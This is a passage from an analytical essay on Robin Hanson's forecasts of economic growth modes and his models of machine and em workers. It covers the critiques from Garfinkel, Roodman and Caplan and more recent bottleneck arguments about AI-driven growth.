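The estimate Hanson called "remarkably precise" looks that way mostly by chance, because it rests on only three speed-ups. One of them compares the size of animal brains with that of the human economy. Even if the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as those three, the chance that it falls within their range is only one half. If only the two purely economic transitions are counted, the chance is one third. Hanson's sum of exponentials fits almost as well and gives next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years.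 In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, though he had shortened the predicted doubling time to days.

Hanson also had to explain why the economy would jump to a faster growth mode, since that mode should have been attractive earlier. His simplest answer was that a new mode may need a minimum scale, density or level of technology. Farming communities could grow quickly while still too small to affect the world total, and the same might be true of a future mode in its early stages.

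Hanson used the second regularity to estimate when the next transition would come. If industry multiplied world product by as much as hunting or farming had, the transition would have come in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson published the figures. The comparison with brain growth gives 2072. Measuring each mode by the growth of its own term, instead of its effect on world product, gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

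### How well the method predicts

Hanson checked the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the preferred model predicted 22-fold; it actually grew 37-fold. Fitted this way, the preferred model put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020, but its doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, was almost unchanged. Hanson concluded that the timing estimates were less reliable than the speed estimates.

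By 1900, however, industrial growth was well under way, so a harder test is a forecast made in 1700 using only the brain, hunting and farming rows of the table. Hanson's method would then predict a next doubling time of 3.7 to 6 years, close to the fitted 6.3 years, though the economy has not yet doubled in much less than 15. The predicted date would be badly wrong, because the method would put the transition no earlier than about AD 3200.

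Both models have overestimated growth since 2000. Extending the fitted curves to 2019 gives about 2.7-fold growth in world product on the preferred model and 2.4-fold on the sum of exponentials. World product only doubled, according to figures David Roodman used in a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. For the mid-2020s, the preferred model implies growth of nearly 6 percent a year and rising, but world product has been growing at a little over 3 percent, which doubles it in about 22 years.

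The June 1998 forecast can still come true, since its 50 years run to 2048. The shorter-range expectations in the growth-mode paper have done worse. Hanson cited Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two writers on the future of computing, for the idea that computers might begin to replace most human labour in the mid-2020s, when a desktop machine would match the brain's raw computing power. Formal models, including his own, suggested that the economy might then double in a year or so, which would be about thirty times the actual growth rate.

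Slow growth today is only weak evidence against a transition soon, because a new mode may be growing inside the old economy. In a discussion of long-run growth, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. When it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to world growth, and a year or two later it adds 10.

### Poor data and continuous acceleration

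The most basic objection is that nobody knows how fast the ancient economy grew. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the usual population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC and concluded that they came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. DeLong used the same estimates, so Hanson's series includes them too.

Garfinkel's main target was hyperbolic growth. The economist Michael Kremer had argued in 1993 that larger populations produce more ideas, so growth speeds up steadily as population rises. Garfinkel tested this by assuming that the growth rate is proportional to $P^b$, where $P$ is population. Growth is exponential if $b=0$ and accelerates if $b$ is positive. Starting in 10,000 BC and adding later data step by step, he found no clear sign that $b$ was above zero until about 1750. A steady farming mode would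 produce the same result. But he put little weight on this finding because the data were so bad, and they are also too poor to establish a doubling time of 909 years.

Christiano defended continuous acceleration in reply. He pointed out that three separate exponentials need more parameters than one accelerating curve, and that they fit very badly after 1500, where the data are best. Hanson's slow industrial transition largely fixes the poor fit but adds another parameter. Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to reveal any acceleration.

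Garfinkel still leaned towards seeing the industrial revolution as a distinct transition, for reasons outside the population data. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and had few of the financial and political institutions of modern economies. The industrial revolution began in Britain, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made little technical progress. If population were the main cause, one would expect China to have industrialised first. Christiano replied that a long list of differences doesn't explain why they all changed together, and that a lead of a few centuries is noise over thousands of years. Garfinkel answered that the economic historian Robert Allen links the changes. In Allen's account, trade raised English wages, and high wages together with cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines.

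Roodman built the most careful model of continuous acceleration, in which growth tends to speed up with size but is also subject to random shocks. When projected from 2019, the model has a median date of 2047 for world product becoming infinite. Roodman took this as a sign of instability, since real output cannot be infinite. He also found that the model predicts some periods poorly. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual world product in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated histories. Growth was also unusually high in 1870 and 1913, and unusually low after 1990. He concluded that the nineteenth century had probably broken with the past, which gives some support to Hanson's view that the economy has passed through distinct growth modes.

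Roodman had two complaints about Hanson's model. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials means that industry already existed two million years ago and has been growing ever since, though for most of that time it was too small to measure. And if new modes keep arriving, the model also predicts infinite output in a finite time. Suppose the next mode doubles every two weeks, each mode lasts nine doublings, and each is 150 times as fast as the one before. The next mode would last 18 weeks, and the infinite series of modes after it would take less than one more day. Hanson had said that it was unreasonable to expect such a series, and that growth would probably reach physical limits within a few decades.

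Steady growth also cannot continue forever. At 3 percent a year, world product would grow by a factor of $10^{86}$ in about 6,700 years, and $10^{86}$ is Roodman's rough figure for the number of atoms in the universe. So growth must eventually slow down whichever model is right, and the dispute is over whether it speeds up first. Garfinkel thought that someone fully convinced of the growth-mode view should consider at least one more jump more likely than not. Christiano's reading of the long record was "maybe, maybe not", which he considered an important change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

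Hanson also looked for support in archaeology. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he said that his model predicted a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago, rather than a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cited excavations that pointed to gradual change, including a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. But an acceleration lasting 95,000 years is hard to reconcile with the 2,400 years implied by the values in his paper. The finds support a gradual transition better than they support the curve he fitted.

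### The 2008 essay and the choice of comparison

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson switched to industry's observed doubling time of 15 years, which made industrial growth about 60 times as fast as growth under farming. He expected the next transition to speed growth up by 60 to 250 times and wrote that the economy would then double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks. His range fits better with the earlier figure of 6.3 years. He said the next transition was already overdue judging by the number of doublings in the hunting and farming eras, but could be expected around 2075 judging by the number in the brain era.

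The essay also proposes that machines able to do most human jobs could meet the condition in Hanson's June 1998 paper. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each too small a part of a rich economy for an improvement in one of them to transform the whole. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of American output. But about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and almost every project needs workers, so machines that could do most human jobs would raise the return on nearly every investment, including the worst.

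Vinge, who wrote for the same issue, praised Hanson's "spectacular insights" and said he avoided "much of the distracting weirdness", though Vinge still found some in the later part, on the lives of machine workers. Hanson quoted the remark on his blog and noted that the published opening was bolder than his last draft. He had written that a change as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions "may" come, but the magazine printed that he expected a more dramatic one.

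Yudkowsky criticized the use of past transitions later that year, in a long debate on the blog he shared with Hanson, which was later published as a book. He argued that statistics about past cases are a good guide to a new case only when the same causes operate. Hunters, farmers and factory workers all had much the same brains, so a transition that changes brains may not belong in the series. Hanson had already answered in the IEEE Spectrum essay that it would be foolish to be confident that every pattern will continue, but also to ignore the few patterns there are.

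In 2008 Vinge was still comparing the singularity with the rise of humankind, and Gizmodo quoted him on the possibility of a runaway that transforms the world within hours. Hanson's table includes roughly the same event as the start of the hunting mode, but lists it as a speed-up of about 150 times, no larger than the others. The table measures human population growth, which was extremely slow for most of two million years even though people were much cleverer than other animals. If superhuman minds also took a long time to turn their abilities into output, Hanson's measure would be the better guide to the economy. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest here, because machines might be able to copy themselves and redesign their own brains, which early humans could not do.

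## Economic models of a world of machine workers, from 1998 to The Age of Em

A factory can make more machines but not more workers, so labour normally grows no faster than the population. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a working paper of October 1998, Hanson used a standard growth model to work out what would happen if factories could make workers too. In 1821, David Ricardo had discussed machines that replace workers, but since then machines had mostly made skilled people more valuable, and most economists expected this to continue. Hanson wanted a model in which machines could first make workers more valuable and later replace them. Horses had gone through both stages, since carriages made them more useful before cars replaced them.

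### How wages rise and then fall

In Hanson's simplest version, world product $Y$ depends on general technology $A$, labour $L$, ordinary computers $M$ and all other capital $K$, which includes education:

$$Y=A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}.$$

The exponents give the effect of each input on output. If $\alpha=0.25$, 1 percent more labour raises output by about a quarter of a percent. Labour is the sum of human work $H$ and work $U$ by machines that can do human jobs. Ordinary computers complement people because a larger $M$ makes each extra worker more productive. Intelligent machines substitute for people because adding a machine to $U$ has the same effect as adding a person to $H$.

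While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, $\alpha Y/H$, so it rises with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers, and the price of a machine determines the wage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine worker costs 100,000 dollars, investors want a return of 50 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 percent a year. The machine has to earn about 85,000 dollars a year, of which 35,000 covers its loss of value. If wages were higher, investors would build more machines until wages came down. Two years later the same machine costs 50,000 dollars and has to earn 42,500 a year, and a person doing the same job can't charge more than that. Wages halve every two years and may fall below what a person needs to live on.

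The growth rate follows from similar reasoning. With steady growth and a constant interest rate, other capital grows as fast as output, at rate $g$. Computers grow at $g+d$, where $d$ is the rate at which their price falls. If technology improves at rate $g_A$ and the population grows at $g_H$, then before machine workers

$$g=\frac{g_A+\alpha g_H+\gamma d}{1-\beta-\gamma}.$$

Once investors build machine workers, labour also grows at $g+d$, which gives

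$$g=\frac{g_A+(\alpha+\gamma)d}{1-\alpha-\beta-\gamma}.$$

Hanson used $\alpha=0.25$, $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=0.02$, population growth of 1.5 percent, technology growth of 1 percent, and computer prices that halve every two years. With these values, the first formula gives $0.0207/0.48$, or 4.3 percent a year, and the second gives $0.1036/0.23$, or 45 percent. The last two rows of the table apply the second formula to slower price declines that Hanson did not consider.

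| Case | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months |
| Some jobs stay human (a share of 0.05) | 31% | 27 months |
| Every job, computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 34 months |
| Every job, computer prices constant | 4.3% | 16 years |

In the third row, the jobs that humans keep are services that people value because a human performs them. In that case, human wages rise with world product even after machines take over all other jobs.

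### What drives the result

Most of the tenfold speed-up comes from assuming that computers keep getting cheaper at the old rate. If computer prices stayed constant, machine workers would raise economic growth only from 2.9 to 4.3 percent. If prices fall at the rate Hanson assumes, the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, faster than the economy, so each one earns less over time.

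The result is also very sensitive to diminishing returns. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 percent. When he raised all three exponents by a fifth and adjusted technology growth to keep the starting rate the same, the doubling time with machine workers fell from 18 months to under 6. He considered his original values conservative, since growth theorists often assume constant or increasing returns.

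He also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, moving less than one percentage point of output from human labour to machines ($\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.241) cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth accelerates without limit. A model that sensitive is of little use for forecasting, and Hanson went back to fixed rates of progress. But the paper also assumes that factories produce capital instantly and that capital never wears out, and both assumptions raise growth. The 18-month estimate therefore rests on cautious assumptions about technology and returns, but optimistic ones about how quickly anyone can build things.

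The simplest version has machines taking over all jobs at once. Hanson's next version lines jobs up by how large an advantage people have over computers, $a$, and lets computers take over the fraction $b$ where that advantage is smallest. At the border between human and computer jobs, both must be equally good value, which requires

$$\frac{a(b)}{1-b}\ \text{to rise in proportion to}\ \frac{Y/H}{P},$$

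where $P$ is the price of computers. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way along the line as in the job a quarter of the way along. For computers to go from a quarter of the jobs to three quarters, the left side has to rise ninefold. Computer prices that halve every two years supply a factor of four in four years, and growth of 22 percent a year in output per person supplies another 2.4. Computers could therefore take half of all jobs in four years. If the human advantage grows without limit in the last few jobs, however, human wages can keep rising, an exception that comes close to what critics now call a bottleneck.

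### From uploads to The Age of Em

In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, a web page that lists the 1998 model, Hanson wrote that he would love to publish a book on such questions. He thought realistic science fiction often combined sound physics with "laughable economic assumptions", while economists ignored the long-term effects of technologies they could already imagine.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumed that brain emulations, or ems, are cheap, that people can copy them and run them at different speeds, and that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a few tweaks. He then applied standard results from many fields, usually assuming competitive markets with little regulation, and kept the details consistent with each other.

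Hanson's treatment of cities illustrates his method. A typical em runs a thousand times as fast as a person. If a person reacts in a tenth of a second, that em reacts in a ten-thousandth, and light travels 30 kilometres in that time. Since a signal must go there and back, two ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other. Workers gain from being close together, so Hanson put most ems in a few dense, hot cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the volume.

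The argument for low wages goes back to *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), which gives the example of a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy can start work immediately because it needs no childhood or law school. It can even start in debt for its own brain and body, as long as its wages cover the repayments and a minimum standard of living. Each copy can make the same choice, so copying continues until wages for contract lawyers fall to the least she will accept. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, although there are more contract lawyers than before. This requires only a few willing uploads, provided they can't agree to limit their numbers.

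Most people would refuse a hard or short life, but the people who accept one are the ones who make copies, so Hanson expected a population that values such a life. In *The Age of Em* he estimated that once scans of about 1,000 people compete for jobs, and engineers find about 1,000 useful mental tweaks, almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. The ems work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. Most are temporary copies that end or retire after a short task.

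Biological humans earn almost nothing in this world and live on what they own. In 1994 Hanson advised readers to hold property and shares and, if possible, to sell part of their future wages. Later, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he proposed insurance against machines taking most jobs. An investment fund would split its assets into two claims. One would pay only if, say, labour force participation fell from above 35 percent to below 10 percent within ten years, and the other would pay if it didn't. Workers would buy the first claim and other investors the second. These schemes help people who have something to invest. Hanson found that human incomes could rise while wages collapsed, but he assumed that humans as a group keep a constant share of capital, which could still leave many people with none.

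The book estimates that the economy would double every month, much faster than in the 1998 model. Hanson based this on the sequence of growth modes and on how quickly factories could reproduce themselves. A 3D printer could print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, it could copy itself in about a week, and if the other half took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Some machines can therefore reproduce quickly, but the economy also needs mines, power stations and chip factories, and the slowest essential items limit how fast the whole economy can grow. Hanson relied mainly on factories being able to make workers as fast as they make other capital, as in the 1998 model. He did not rely on the speed of em minds, which he thought should not increase growth much.

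### Who gets copied

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, attacked the book in a review on the economics website Econlib. Hanson reasons about ems by analogy with ordinary people, but in his scenario employers copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan expected them to choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and to treat the copies as slaves. In another Econlib post (2016), he suggested that copying would also make threats more effective, because an owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then know how much to demand from all the others. He wrote in a third post (2016) that if he was right, at least 90 percent of the book's details were wrong.

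Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*. Caplan then lowered his figure to 80 percent, but in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 usable claims, or 63 percent. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's assumption that ems are robot-like. Hanson argued that the best evidence about the most productive ems is the most productive people today, who aren't like robots at all. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he added that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or die against their will.

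Hanson also argued from history that most people have not been slaves, although Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, found that some statements in Hanson's summary of the research were wrong. A bigger problem is that today's most productive people can quit, as Caplan noted, so their behaviour is weak evidence about workers who can't. Hanson's own 1994 essay partly supports Caplan. In it, he expected lenders to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", and thought that someone would probably use drugs or even torture to change uploads' values if that worked.

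The dispute matters much more for the book's chapters on love, religion and politics than for its economics. An em's labour costs an employer roughly the price of the hardware, whether the em is a slave or a free worker at subsistence wages. Hanson similarly wrote that low wages remove most of the profit from owning em slaves.

Caplan also doubted that humans would keep their property. Ems would live through millennia in one human year, so a 0.5 percent chance of expropriation in each em generation becomes a chance of about 40 percent in each human year. Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", and that he could say little about what happened after the em era, which he expected to last a year or two. The 0.5 percent is a guess, but Hanson's calculation that humans get richer depends on their property surviving very many em generations.

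Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, was more interested in the method. Futurists usually write several scenarios to cover a range of possibilities, while Hanson built a single very detailed one. Sandberg noted the usual criticism that each added detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely. Twenty independent details that are each 90 percent likely have only a 12 percent chance of all being true. Hanson accepted this and put the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, but he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of futures if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 percent overall. Sandberg thought the economic argument was fairly robust whatever the social details. If capital can turn almost directly into labour, the economy will probably grow radically, whether the workers are ems or another kind of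 AI.

### Trained models instead of emulations

In 2016 Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. Instead, companies now sell trained models that do many professional tasks, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Much of *The Age of Em* does not obviously apply to these models, which have no human childhood, family or prime of life.

The 1998 model applies much better to current AI, because it only requires machines that can do human jobs and become cheaper. A company can copy a trained model as easily as an em, without asking its consent or finding a volunteer to scan. Developers also train their models to follow instructions, so today's AI workers look more like the ones Caplan described than the ones Hanson did.

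Hanson does not expect these models to transform the economy soon. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, he called current AI a "general purpose technology", like the internet, and predicted that its big impact would take decades. He had left graduate school in 1984 to join an earlier AI boom, "gullibly swallowing the hype", and expected this one to end like the others. He also wrote that he was following the technical details less closely this time and didn't need them to see the big picture. But he still expects a transition in the next few centuries. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he names AI as the most likely cause, "perhaps also in more alien forms" than emulations. The economy might then double every few months or faster.

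This is compatible with the 1998 model, in which machines have little effect on growth while they do few jobs. There are signs of that first phase now. Tyler Cowen, another economist at George Mason, said in a talk about life after human-level AI that AI has made him busier because the rewards for working harder have gone up. But the model also has a second phase, in which machines do most jobs, and neither the internet nor earlier general purpose technologies reached it. Past booms are therefore a better guide to how quickly firms adopt AI than to what happens once it can do nearly everything.

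### Bottlenecks in growth models

In his short verdict on the book, Caplan predicted that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone a month, because zoning alone might prevent it, as might shortages of land or key resources. Hanson replied that one could have said the same before farming and before industry, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. This is a fair answer to "never" but a weaker one on timing, since he accepted that similar obstacles had probably delayed farming and industry, and that regulation would delay the em economy too.

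Charles Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives a more precise version of the bottleneck argument. Jones, a Stanford economist who has worked at Anthropic since June 2026, compares the economy to a chain of complementary tasks that is only as strong as its weakest link. As machines speed up some tasks, the tasks people still do limit total output. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity and computers spread. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 percent if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, but expects this to take decades.

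The disagreement with Hanson's 1998 model is over how much the economy depends on the remaining human tasks. Hanson's formula has an elasticity of substitution of one, which means that better machines always raise output further, even if some jobs stay human forever. With an elasticity of one half, if people still do tasks worth 5 percent of output and machines become infinitely productive at the rest, output rises by a factor of $1/0.05=20$ and then stops. That is about four doublings, so growth could still be very fast for a while, but it would end unless people got better at their tasks or machines took those over too.

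Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek distinguish two effects in their review of growth models with AI. Capital that can do human work can in effect replicate itself, which usually speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income. Capital that can do research can also improve itself, which speeds up growth further. Hanson's main model includes only the first effect. Korinek has since studied automated AI research with Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that Korinek warns full automation of that research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Korinek now leads research at Anthropic, where Jones also works. The company has a stake in the answer, but the two still expect very different speeds. Human researchers would no longer limit the pace of fully automated research, but new products would still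 have to get through factories, regulators and any other slow steps.

More discussion may not settle the matter soon. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups remain far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests this may be due more to their starting beliefs than to their beliefs about AI. The argument between Caplan and Hanson fits this explanation. Caplan gave monthly doubling a prior probability near zero because almost all fantastic claims are false, while Hanson started from two earlier occasions when growth sped up more than fiftyfold.
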